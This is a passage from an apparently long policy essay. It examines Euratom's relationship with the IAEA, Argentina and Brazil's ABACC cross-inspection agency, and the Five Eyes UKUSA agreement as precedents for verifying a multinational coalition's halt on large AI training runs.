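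American officials were split, according to Fischer. Some wanted the IAEA, which was largely an American creation, to inspect US exports to Western Europe. Others thought Euratom's safeguards would strengthen Western European unity and the region's ties to the United States, and they won. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were deeply committed to supranational institutions in Europe, to which states cede some authority. Sending in American inspectors would have weakened the institution they were trying to build. The US Atomic Energy Commission objected, and Bernard Baruch, who had presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, wrote to Eisenhower for reassurance that Euratom would not be inspecting itself.

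The fiercest opponent was Sterling Cole, an American and the IAEA's first head. In May 1958 he wrote to Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, arguing that the arrangement undermined his agency's central purpose. He also warned that other regions could ask for the same privilege and that there would soon be demands for a "Latinatom". Cole lost the argument, and Latin America later got a regional inspectorate of its own, ABACC, but in that system two former rivals check each other and the IAEA works alongside them.

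Calling Euratom "self-inspection" was a little unfair, because the inspectors and the inspected came from different countries and did not always trust each other. France had as much reason as anyone to watch West German plutonium. But to a government outside the alliance, the six member states looked like one party. Cole's point about precedent is also hard to dismiss. If a halt coalition of democracies cleared its own members, China could set up an inspectorate with Russia and ask the coalition to believe its findings.

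### The deadlock over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union began pressing the dispute seriously in the 1960s, while negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the United States. By 1966 the main issue still open between them was how to verify that states without nuclear weapons were not making them. The American negotiator George Bunn was present for much of what followed and describes it in a short memoir, *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn 2006).

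Soviet negotiators insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which they accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. They were worried about West Germany, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union a generation earlier and West Germany was now building plants that could produce bomb material. West Germany and Italy refused because some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet citizens, and because the two governments were not yet sure they wanted to give up the right to nuclear weapons permanently. They also objected on commercial grounds. Fischer recalls that states without nuclear weapons feared industrial espionage and resented a treaty that would exempt their competitors in Britain, France and the United States from inspection. The Soviet Union refused inspection even of its own civilian plants.

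Washington struggled to reconcile the treaty with its allies' wishes. Its first draft, in August 1965, called for "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards", and "equivalent" could have meant Euratom's. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands seemed ready to accept some outside inspection, but the Euratom members couldn't agree on a position. Some American diplomats, worried about relations with Bonn and Rome, suggested leaving inspection out of the treaty, and the American draft of 1966 did so.

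The idea that broke the deadlock came from the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He proposed that Euratom act like a company's bookkeepers, who keep the accounts day to day, and the IAEA like an outside auditor, who periodically checks that they are doing it properly. Experts from the Euratom countries were divided when American officials raised the idea with them, and West Germany and Italy were still opposed.

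In Geneva, Bunn and one colleague began informal talks with two members of the Soviet delegation whom they had got to know on walks in the mountains. One of them, Roland Timerbaev, suggested that states might accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", so that Euratom's members could sign one joint agreement with the agency. Bunn included this in a draft with the bookkeeping idea. Neither side had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The head of the American delegation privately told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, what had really happened.

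After changes to satisfy NATO members, the two governments presented the text in January 1968. It didn't mention Euratom by name. It required every state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, alone or jointly, and left the parties to settle later how much the agency could see.

### What the auditor got

The Euratom countries used the time between signing the NPT and ratifying it to bargain. Bunn says they delayed ratification until the IAEA had adopted inspection rules they could accept, and could have refused to ratify if the talks went badly. But according to Fischer, the United States could no longer legally supply fuel to Belgian, Italian or West German reactors until those countries had ratified the treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards over all their nuclear material.

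The IAEA's new rules, which its board approved in 1971, kept human inspections to a minimum. In normal operation, inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" in plants that a government had declared. The 1973 agreement combined the work of the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA kept the right to verify for itself, but had to take account of how effective Euratom's system was. This allowed the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons to ratify the NPT in 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977. France's separate agreement took effect in 1981. The IAEA still inspects fairly rarely in France. *Inspections*, in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes Commission inspections there as far more numerous than the IAEA's.

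In 1992 Euratom and the IAEA began what they called a new partnership approach, under which they would share instruments and visit plants together. Fischer says that by 2000 this had cut the number of IAEA inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states by nearly a quarter. In 2016 about 60 per cent of Euratom's inspections were joint. Euratom (2025) told the IAEA's General Conference that joint inspections and common tools were still central to the relationship.

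Sharing equipment saves money and spares plants duplicate visits, but it makes the auditor less independent. If two inspectors rely on the same camera and it fails, both will miss the same thing. This matters more to a suspicious outsider than to a member that already trusts the common inspectorate. An auditor for AI would need some instruments of its own, even if they cost more.

### A clean record, and a missing ship's cargo

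Euratom has a good reputation among its own officials. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, credits its legal powers with ensuring that no major case of diversion has come to light since 1958. That claim needs some testing, because a system that missed diversions could also have a clean record.

The Commission has used its powers against companies. In August 1990, it decided to put Advanced Nuclear Fuels of Lingen, in West Germany, under outside management for four months because the firm had shipped 130 kilograms of enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. In February 2006, it formally warned the operator of Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, over its accounting for nuclear material. Both penalties were for losing track of material, not for a government taking it.

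Other members were sometimes reluctant to discuss such cases. In April 1991 a British MP asked about the outcome of the Lingen investigation and what it implied for safeguards in Britain. A minister replied that it was not for the British government to comment, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 April 1991 vol 189 c622W* (1991). Members of a halt coalition would have to act on findings about each other, which is difficult if they are reluctant to discuss them.

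Some problems came to light without Euratom. In April 1987 the West German nuclear firm Nukem told state prosecutors that it had found evidence of bribery and deception in what became the Transnuklear affair. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* traces the affair from a small scandal to large-scale embezzlement that also involved plutonium. In December 1991 the Scottish site of Dounreay announced an apparent loss of uranium-235. The operator and the government attributed it to an accounting error found during a stocktake. *Dounreay's 'lost' Uranium* (1992), a report by the campaign group Northern European Nuclear Information Group, disputed that the official statements were complete.

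The "Plumbat" affair is the hardest case for Euratom's record. In 1968 the ship *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with 200 tons of uranium oxide meant for SAICA, an Italian paint company, but the cargo never arrived. TIME's 1977 investigation, *Uranium*, concluded that it had been transferred to another ship in the eastern Mediterranean and taken to Israel.

Two months after the ship sailed, Euratom made a routine enquiry to SAICA and learned that the uranium wasn't there. It opened an investigation but had no police powers, and after a few months it asked Western security services for help. It also reported the loss to the United States, where officials reacted calmly. A West German investigation began in 1969 and stopped abruptly soon afterwards, for reasons TIME could not explain. The affair became public in 1977, and that July a British MP asked whether anything was missing besides the 200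 tons (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 July 1977 vol 934 c442W*, 1977).

Euratom's accounting revealed that the uranium was missing, but too late to get it back. By the estimates of Scher and colleagues, a lost shipment of about 200 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in two months, so a coalition would need to confirm chip deliveries within days.

Whether this was a "major" diversion depends on how one counts. An American nuclear expert told TIME that uranium oxide was a very low-level mineral and not bomb material, and it does need much more work to become that. But the Commission's own regulation counts nuclear materials in "effective kilograms", with one kilogram of plutonium equal to ten tonnes of natural uranium. The missing cargo contained about 170 tonnes of uranium, so it counted the same as 17 kilograms of plutonium. The unit is for accounting and doesn't measure how close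 material is to a bomb. Still, the treaty's test is whether material went to its declared use, and by that test the whole shipload was diverted.

The strength of Kilb's claim also depends on how likely the system is to catch a diversion. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that some member had secretly diverted material on a large scale. If Euratom would have caught half of such cases, a clean record lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If it would have caught a fifth, the chance is still about 8 per cent. Inspectors might learn nothing about an undeclared plant from accounts and seals at declared ones, so a clean record would barely lower the chance that such a plant existed.

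In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run an extensive weapons programme that IAEA safeguards had missed, partly because the safeguards covered only declared plants. The IAEA has since gained wider rights to look for undeclared activity, which have applied in the EU since 2004. There is no sign of a similar programme in any Euratom country, but Euratom's members also lacked Iraq's reasons to hide one. France could make weapons openly, and West Germany had American protection and a great deal to lose. Euratom's record is therefore weaker evidence that inspection worked than that its members kept to the rules, for which the evidence is good.

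### What China could ask for

If a halt coalition of allies wanted China to join, or to stop AI work of its own in return, China would be roughly where the Soviet Union was in 1965. Inspectors chosen by the coalition's members would be telling China that those members had all stopped. Giving the inspectors stronger powers would not help much. Soviet negotiators wanted IAEA inspectors even though Euratom's inspectors already had stronger powers.

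Plumbat gives some support to that suspicion. Euratom knew of a large loss within months and turned to Western governments, but the public didn't hear about it until about eight years later. At the time, no outside auditor had a right to see Euratom's accounts. China would have good reason to ask for an auditor with a right to be told of missing chips or unexplained computing at the same time as the coalition's own inspectorate. Without that right, an audit would cover only what the members chose to show.

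The bookkeeper-and-auditor model looks like the best available answer, and a coalition could prepare for it from the start. It could keep its chip registers, shipping records and monitoring logs in a form that outsiders could check years later, with seals to show that nobody had altered them. It could also copy Timerbaev's wording and let members accept outside inspection individually or together. The coalition could then add an auditor without renegotiating the whole agreement.

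West Germany and Italy feared that Soviet inspectors would see their reactors. Members of a halt coalition would object more strongly to Chinese inspectors, fearing that they would see training code, chip designs and the security of data centres. The members would want to limit the auditor to a few agreed places, as the Europeans did in the 1970s. Each limit would make the audit easier to accept but less likely to find anything. The members might reasonably demand the same access in China, a concession Soviet negotiators never had to make. The NPT set different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons, but China would have no obvious claim to be exempt from inspection under a halt that bound it too.

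There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA to appoint. The agency was already eight years old when the NPT talks stalled over inspection, and its agreement with Euratom still did not take effect until 1977. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause after about 19 months. If a coalition began to set up an auditor only when China asked for one, it would probably be too late.

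## ABACC: two former rivals who inspect each other

For more than three decades, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Only Brazilians inspect Argentine sites, and only Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. ABACC says this rule, known as cross-inspection, is meant to keep the results impartial. Argentina and Brazil were rivals who became partners, whereas Euratom's six founders were already military allies when they signed its treaty. The two countries began visiting each other's nuclear plants before they had any treaty about it.

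### Visits first, then a treaty

In the late 1970s military governments ruled Argentina and Brazil, and neither would join the NPT, which they saw as discriminatory. Both worked on enriching uranium, which makes reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. A secret Brazilian study in 1981 concluded that Argentina could build a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. In 1984 a secret paper from Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes, among the aims of Brazil's nuclear programme. No evidence has emerged that either country built a weapon.

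The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 but carried out only the parts on safety and radiation protection. Relations improved after civilian presidents took office, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 Argentina let a Brazilian delegation into its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The next year an Argentine delegation of scientists and enrichment experts visited the Brazilian centrifuge plant at Iperó, near São Paulo. Both delegations knew enough to judge what they saw, though these were visits rather than inspections.

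Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of ABACC, described what happened next in *Afternoon Session*, a talk from May 1996. He had reason to present ABACC well, but he was frank about its problems. In July 1990 the two governments asked their technical staff to write a common set of accounting rules for nuclear material. The plan was for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other country directly. Nobody had mentioned a new agency or the IAEA to the people drafting the rules.

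The presidents announced the common system in November 1990, and ad hoc mutual inspections began in December. In January 1991 the countries exchanged lists of their nuclear plants and material. In July they signed the treaty that created ABACC, and it took effect in December. They also signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that month (on 13 December, according to the IAEA), which took effect on 4 March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

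Inspections started within weeks of the presidents' decision, and the treaty took eight months. The decision itself came ten years after the first cooperation agreement. A halt coalition could not wait that long, but close allies might not need to, because they would start with more trust than Argentina and Brazil had in 1980.

The order of events is also some of the best evidence that governments find a partner's inspectors easier to accept than an international agency's. Both countries had long refused to open all their nuclear work to the IAEA, and they let each other's inspectors in before the IAEA's. Marzo recalled that the technical staff were very surprised when their governments asked them to negotiate with the IAEA too. They had modelled their common system on older IAEA rules for individual plants, and had to rewrite it to match the rules for a country's entire nuclear industry.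 Brazil's congress then took two years to approve the four-party agreement, and Marzo thought the delay helped because it gave ABACC time to get ready.

### How cross-inspection works

ABACC is a small common inspectorate that borrows most of its staff. A commission of four heads it, with two members from each country so that neither side can outvote the other. In 1996 the members were the heads of the two national nuclear authorities and a diplomat from each foreign ministry. Planning and evaluation, operations, accounting, and technical support each had one Brazilian and one Argentine permanent officer. The two most senior officers swapped the top job every year.

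The inspectors work for national nuclear bodies and join ABACC only for particular missions. The governments propose names, the commission approves a list, and the permanent staff choose from it. ABACC tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who concentrated on the books and measurements, with someone who had run or designed the type of plant being inspected and was more likely to notice alterations. The inspectors' own countries kept paying their salaries, while ABACC paid their travel costs and a daily allowance that Marzo called very good. ABACC's permanent officers earned about twice the usual salary for similar work at home, partly to make them more independent.

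During a mission the inspectors answer only to ABACC. Yet Marzo also said that they were proud to represent their country, and that they took the job seriously because it would be very bad for their country if the neighbour built a bomb. This personal motive is at odds with the formal rule, but it may be what makes cross-inspection effective. In the terms of the earlier worked example, ABACC's inspectors have something like a friend's access and a rival's reason to report. However, nobody has measured whether they are less lenient than other inspectors, and Marzo is not a neutral judge.

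Cross-checking extends to laboratories. ABACC has none of its own, so it sends uranium samples taken in Brazil to Argentine laboratories and Argentine samples to Brazilian ones. In 1996 it used about four laboratories in each country. Moving the samples was difficult and expensive, but the exchange meant that no laboratory reported on its own country's uranium.

Surprise visits began in early 1995 at a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base. Marzo said his Argentine counterpart would tell him that an unannounced inspection was likely within the next four weeks, then organise it without him. Because Marzo was Brazilian, he learned nothing more until it was over. Because of the plant's sensitivity, the team consisted of an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer. They needed no visa and took about three days to travel, prepare and reach the gate. The operator had a list of people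 authorised to make such visits and could delay them for two hours at most. The inspection then went ahead even if nobody from the Brazilian authorities had arrived.

Keeping the inspection date from the inspected country's officer guards against the leaks that are likely among allies, and a halt coalition could easily copy this rule. The two-hour limit would be less useful. An operator who had rearranged an enrichment plant to make bomb material would struggle to undo this in two hours, but a data centre could switch from a banned training run to permitted work in minutes, so inspectors would need automatic records from before they arrived.

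### A refusal that reached a president

ABACC's inspectors once found an anomaly at a plant, but the operator refused to give them the information they asked for. The inspectors returned to headquarters and reported that they could reach no conclusion about the plant's nuclear material. ABACC's evaluation officers told the secretary general, who sent a fax to the four members of the commission. The member from the foreign ministry of the country concerned told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president asked the people in charge to cooperate, and a week later ABACC had the information and could carry out the inspection.

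Marzo told this story to show how quickly a two-country system can settle a dispute. The IAEA would have had to take the matter to its board, which might not meet for another three months, and he thought a solution could then take years. He did not name the country or the plant, so outsiders cannot check the story or learn what the anomaly was.

The case is good evidence that ABACC can overcome an obstructive operator, but it tells us much less about what would happen if the government itself were cheating, because the fax would then go to the people who had ordered the concealment. ABACC's formal procedure has the same weakness. *Three Decades of ABACC*, by Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), all ABACC staff, says that the commission must tell a country about any anomaly there, and must tell both countries if one has broken its commitments. The country at fault must then put things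 right, but ABACC cannot force it to.

Even a week would be too long for some AI disputes. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a site with 10,000 H100 chips could finish about six banned training runs in that time. A coalition could borrow the MIRI draft's rule that operators must switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. An operator would then lose computing time for as long as it refused inspection, which would give it a reason to settle quickly.

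### The amount of inspecting

ABACC's work grew quickly in its first four years, as Marzo's figures show.

| Year | Inspections | Inspector-days on site | All inspector-days, including preparation and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11 | 28 | 114 |
| 1993 | 35 | 106 | 373 |
| 1994 | 186 | 562 | 1,506 |
| 1995 | 144 | 683 | 1,489 |

Many of the 1994 inspections were one-off checks that plants matched the designs their operators had declared. The inspectors also became more efficient, as ABACC paid for about four days of an inspector's time per day on site in 1992 and just over two by 1995. Its 1996 budget was $3.5 million, not counting inspectors' salaries. Marzo called that budget a lot of money for the two countries. The United States helped with training and gave $400,000 for surveillance equipment.

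ABACC reports that its 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025. That is about 1.6 per facility, close to Euratom's figure for its larger installations in 2016. Total effort seems to have fallen since the 1990s. In 2023 ABACC's inspectors worked 874 days, including travel and paperwork, about 40 per cent fewer than in 1995, although they had slightly more places to cover. They no longer had to draw up first inventories, they could share work with the IAEA, and they had 39 surveillance cameras. Marzo had named surveillance as a weak point in 1996.

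By 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, more than 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. Surprise visits began in 1995, so they have averaged about 12 a year. ABACC uses them at enrichment plants rather than spreading them evenly over all 75 facilities. ABACC's *Our Work* also describes short-notice random inspections at plants that make reactor fuel. An even spread would give each facility about a one in six chance of a surprise visit in any year, much like Euratom's installations in 2016. If half of the 12 visits went to the two countries' five enrichment plants, each plant would get more than one a year.

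### Military bases and hidden centrifuges

Unlike Euratom, ABACC has no general exemption for defence. Its treaty allows only peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but Marzo stressed that inspectors could still examine military activities. A navy may enrich uranium for a ship's reactor, for example, as long as it accepts inspection. In Brazil, ABACC's safeguards covered all of the armed forces' nuclear work.

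That is the rule a halt coalition would want for military data centres, and ABACC is evidence that two states can accept it, though Marzo mentioned many practical difficulties with the military hierarchy, secrets and the other installations on the same base. It helped that neither country had nuclear weapons to protect, whereas some members of a halt coalition might have secret military AI systems when they joined.

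Inspectors on a naval base still have to work around what the navy wants to hide. In 2004 this led to a dispute between Brazil and the IAEA over a new enrichment plant at Resende, which used centrifuges the navy had developed. Brazil put the centrifuges behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them in full, saying it had to protect its technology. The IAEA wanted to be sure the panels did not conceal any diversion of uranium. Late that year they agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden, but inspectors could check the pipes and valves that led in and out of the covered area.

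This is managed access, and it works reasonably well for enrichment because inspectors can learn a lot without seeing the machines. They can measure the uranium that enters and leaves, and wipe surfaces to collect particles that would reveal whether anyone had enriched the uranium too far. Developing such methods still took years of experiments with foreign laboratories. ABACC (2025) reported that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants in December 2025. The course was held partly at the Resende plant, and the navy's technology centre helped to run it.

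Close cooperation with the IAEA also took time. The four-party agreement requires the two agencies to reach independent conclusions but also to avoid unnecessary duplication, and Marzo pointed out in 1996 that these aims conflict. Five or six inspectors sometimes turned up at a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna, and used ABACC's when their own broke. The agencies now share equipment and have common software for auditing accounts, but Marzo complained in 2025 that the IAEA had never seriously discussed how to use regional inspectorates' findings in its own evaluations. After more than 30 years of inspection by a neighbour, the IAEA had not much reduced its own inspections, and by his figures about 37 per cent of its safeguards spending still went on countries that Euratom or ABACC already inspected.

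### Sites that nobody has declared

ABACC is weakest at finding what a country has not reported. When asked in 1996 whether ABACC could follow up a suspicious press report, Marzo admitted that he could not point to any treaty article giving it that right. But he was sure it would get access if it had a good reason, because a refusal would cause a serious political problem.

Marzo gave the example of a large plant near Buenos Aires for reprocessing spent fuel, which Argentina had begun building and then abandoned. The site held no nuclear material, so Argentina did not have to tell ABACC anything about it, but ABACC asked to look anyway. Its inspectors confirmed that construction had stopped and found that some parts were already gone. Marzo thought this kind of access was much easier to get between two countries than through an international agency. He also said he did not know what would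 happen if relations between Argentina and Brazil went bad.

Informal contact also helped. Few people in either country knew how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and nearly all of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors. A group of enrichment experts from both countries met about every six months. Marzo believed that a secret programme was unlikely to go unnoticed among people who were always in touch, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. The most advanced AI work might depend on a similarly small group, so regular meetings between researchers and inspectors from different member states could be worthwhile. But a government that wanted a secret programme would presumably choose people who could keep quiet about it.

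The IAEA deals with undeclared sites through the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives its inspectors more information and lets them visit places where a country has declared no nuclear material. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted it. In *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (2012), Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich argue that ABACC is no substitute. Jonas and Goorevich worked for the US government, and Carlson had run Australia's safeguards office. They point out that the four-party agreement gives the IAEA no routine right to visit undeclared places. Each year, therefore, the IAEA can conclude only that the declared material is still in peaceful use, not that the two countries have declared everything.

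Brazil objects that the protocol puts more burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm. It has also complained about the expense and the effect on its nuclear industry. In May 2026, Brazil (2026) told an NPT review conference that such protocols were "voluntary, sovereign instruments", and that efforts to strengthen safeguards should take account of arrangements such as ABACC. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor still recommends that Brazil accept a protocol.

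Some of ABACC's defenders have another objection, which matters more for inspection among friends. They say that the Additional Protocol turns inspectors into something like intelligence agents, and that hunting for secret sites would damage the trust ABACC exists to build. They may be right about the effect on relations, but a coalition that avoids such searches for fear of implying suspicion limits what its inspectors can find. The defenders concede that ABACC's system cannot yet give assurances about undeclared sites. They suggest wider use of swipe samples, which can detect tiny traces of nuclear material and seem less accusatory than a search. Computing leaves no such traces, so an AI coalition would have to rely more on chip records, power use and national technical means.

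In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 46 governments that coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, ended seven years of debate over the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology. It made the Additional Protocol the normal condition for a sale, but allowed a regional arrangement such as ABACC to serve in the meantime. Jonas and colleagues think that ABACC's mutual inspections, and its record with no reported problems, persuaded the group to allow this. They add that the group might not trust a new arrangement elsewhere that lacked this history. A new halt coalition would also lack such a record.

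Marzo also said in 1996 that Argentina and Brazil would refuse any IAEA request to visit a factory that made centrifuges but would never hold nuclear material. The equivalent in a halt would be a member refusing to let inspectors into its chip factories, where monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. Without that access, inspectors would find it much harder to know whether the member had declared all its chips.

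### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is building a conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarine. According to *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026), Brazil and Australia are set to become the first states without nuclear weapons to own nuclear-powered attack submarines. Inspectors can't easily check uranium inside a submarine at sea, and a navy would not want to reveal when the boat is in port or how its reactor works.

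Under Article 13 of the four-party agreement, a country that wants to use nuclear material in a submarine must negotiate special procedures with the IAEA. The material stays under those procedures while it powers the vessel. This is stricter than the standard IAEA agreement, which allows safeguards to lapse for such fuel. The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) recounts the talks. Brazil asked for the talks in December 2021 and submitted a proposal the following May, which a working paper by Brazil (2022) discusses. IAEA officials visited the relevant sites that autumn and offered their own ideas. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for a prototype reactor on land, and inspectors tested a way to check the reactor's design without exposing sensitive details.

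Any final arrangement has to go to the IAEA's board. In May 2026, more than four years after Brazil first asked for the procedures, it said consultations to develop them were still under way. ABACC takes part in these talks, but it and Brazil haven't been able to settle the matter by themselves.

In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, welcomed Brazil's cooperation with the two agencies, opposed any parallel process outside the IAEA's secretariat, and said the arrangement should let the IAEA do its job throughout the programme. That position is reasonable, but Australia has an interest in the outcome because it will need an arrangement for its own submarines. Members of a halt coalition with secret military data centres might likewise support generous terms for each other. A coalition would do better to agree on how to inspect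 such sites before anyone joined, since a four-year dispute could outlast the halt.

Past restraint also doesn't guarantee a country's future intentions. In September 2025 Brazil's energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, said the country might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025). He presented this as a long-term question, not a change of policy, and Brazil's constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities. But remarks like his are a good reason for Argentina to keep inspecting Brazil, even though it now trusts the country.

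### A looser arrangement than Euratom

Jonas and colleagues describe ABACC as broadly similar to Euratom. Marzo said Argentina and Brazil had wanted something like Euratom but ended up with something quite different. The main difference is that they kept their national safeguards authorities. Gonzalez and colleagues warn against mistaking ABACC for a joint authority over the two countries' nuclear industries.

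| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 2 |
| Who receives companies' reports | the European Commission | the national authority, which reports to ABACC |
| Inspectors | permanent staff of the Commission | experts on loan from national bodies |
| Military nuclear material | largely exempt | covered, with special procedures for submarine fuel |
| Response to a violation | the Commission can penalise companies | ABACC tells both governments, and the one at fault must act |

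One disadvantage of ABACC's approach is that operators, national authorities, ABACC and the IAEA all have to deal with each other, which Marzo called complicated. The approach also costs the countries money at home. Brazil's safeguards division grew from six people when Marzo worked there to 12 or 14 by 1996. Another disadvantage is that an operator's report passes through its own government before ABACC sees it, so a dishonest government could alter it, and inspectors would have to catch the change during an inspection.

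However, many possible members of a halt coalition would probably find ABACC's powers easier to accept than Euratom's. ABACC can't penalise a company or put a plant under outside management. It sends a neighbour's experts to look and tells both governments what they found. A government that would refuse to take orders from an outside body might still accept that, but the coalition would have to rely on its members to act when inspectors found something wrong.

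### Two partners and a lopsided group

The obvious objection to ABACC as a model is that it has only two members, and they resemble each other. With two countries, it is clear who should inspect whom. If Brazil obstructs Argentine inspectors, Argentina can obstruct Brazilian ones in return. And if Argentine inspectors find something wrong, they can't wait for another member to complain first.

This arrangement would work differently in a larger group. If every member of a coalition of ten inspected all the others, there would be 90 combinations of inspecting and inspected state, compared with two for ABACC. A common inspectorate that never sent inspectors to their own country could avoid that, but it would preserve only part of what makes cross-inspection work. An inspector from one of nine other members may feel less responsible for catching a cheat than an Argentine inspector does in Brazil,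 and their government may prefer that another member make the accusation.

Unequal size would make the problem worse. A member with one small data centre could not credibly threaten to retaliate against a member with 40 large ones. It might also depend on the larger member for trade or military protection, which would give it a strong reason to overlook what it found. ABACC offers little guidance on this, because neither Argentina nor Brazil relies on the other for its defence.

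ABACC's two members are not perfectly matched, though. An undated ABACC table lists 51 facilities in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, and only Brazil is building a nuclear submarine. For roughly the first year, all surprise visits were in Brazil, because Argentina's enrichment plant was closed for reconstruction. The arrangement survived these differences. It probably needs each country to have something the other worries about, rather than equal numbers of sites.

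A halt coalition could apply this by choosing inspectors from the member that would lose most if a particular state cheated. Two countries with competing AI industries might watch each other more carefully than either would watch a distant friend. But they would have more reason to worry about their commercial secrets, especially if inspectors came on loan, as ABACC's do, and later returned to jobs in the same field. Cross-inspection also gives no protection if two members agree to ignore each other's violations, so an independent auditor would still be useful, as the IAEA is in Argentina and Brazil.

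Nobody has yet tested whether the model works elsewhere. *Analyzing ABACC as a System* (Wright 2020), from Sandia National Laboratories, sketches a version for Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which also have nuclear ambitions and a history of rivalry, but no such agency exists. Marzo (2025) still describes ABACC as the world's only two-country safeguards body. He blames the lack of imitators partly on the IAEA and other governments, which he says have not encouraged regional systems. Another likely reason is that few pairs of rivals have had the advantages Argentina and Brazil had. By 1990, both had replaced military rule with elected governments and had already shown each other their most sensitive plants.

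## Five Eyes: sharing intelligence without inspecting each other

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share closely guarded secrets about outsiders through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but they have no equivalent of Euratom or ABACC. Nothing in the released text of the partnership's founding agreement gives one member the right to inspect another. A halt coalition could still learn from the Five Eyes, because inspectors who visit declared sites struggle to find undeclared ones, and intelligence services are better placed to look for them.

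### What the members hand over

Britain and the United States signed the agreement now called UKUSA in March 1946 to continue their wartime work on intercepted messages. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a press release from America's National Security Agency (NSA). The terms described here come from the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a revision that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had informally agreed to by October 1956.

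The agreement covers communications intelligence, which is what an agency learns by intercepting and studying other countries' messages. Each side gives the other its raw intercepts, decoded messages and analysis "continuously, currently, and without request". Sharing without request is important because an agency can't ask for an intercept it doesn't know about.

A party can exclude some of its intercepts, or the intelligence drawn from them, from the exchange only if the other party agrees. It can withhold methods, such as how it broke a code, without agreement when its "special interests so require", but it must tell the other party and describe what it is keeping back. It also decides how much description is enough. Under NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) and the other appendices of that year, neither side had to reveal where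 or how it had intercepted a message.

The agency that produced a piece of intelligence controls who else receives it. Britain can't pass American material to Australia without American consent. Britain and the United States also need each other's consent before giving communications intelligence to a country outside the group or to anyone who would exploit it commercially. Either party can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

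These terms are 70 years old and may have changed. In 2017, the campaign group Privacy International sued American agencies for records of the alliance. It had received some records, but not the current agreement, when it published *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*.

A halt coalition could copy the rule that a member must announce what it is withholding. A government that kept inspectors out of part of a data centre, for example, would have to list the area and explain roughly what was there. Other members would then know where to press for managed access. The rule would not help against a government that left a secret site off the list.

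### Liaison officers and invited guests

UKUSA relies on each party to hand over what it promised. Neither can search the other's files for intercepts it should have received, and the agreement provides for no outside auditor. The partners can tolerate this because a lapse usually deprives them only of some information about a third country. In a halt coalition, however, a member that concealed a data centre might be breaking the coalition's central promise.

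Liaison officers are the closest thing the Five Eyes have to inspectors. Each party keeps a senior officer in the other's country, and liaison staff normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the host's agencies that produce communications intelligence. But the host decides whom they can approach with questions, and it can keep them out of any area that holds material it doesn't share. If a halt coalition gave resident inspectors the same terms, each member could choose which areas to keep them out of.

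Members have also inspected each other by invitation. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) reports that in 1976 New Zealand asked the communications security directors of the British and Australian signals agencies to inspect its arrangements. New Zealand's security service had admitted in 1975 that it could no longer do such technical inspections itself. The visitors' report strengthened the case for a single national agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), which began work in September 1977.

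A government that wants to find its own weaknesses has good reason to help inspectors, so this case is a poor guide to how an ally would treat inspectors looking for violations. Security tests might still be a good way to begin. Every member of a halt coalition would lose if someone stole a powerful AI model from one of them, so they could invite each other to test their data centres' security before agreeing to anything more intrusive.

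### Whether friends spy on each other

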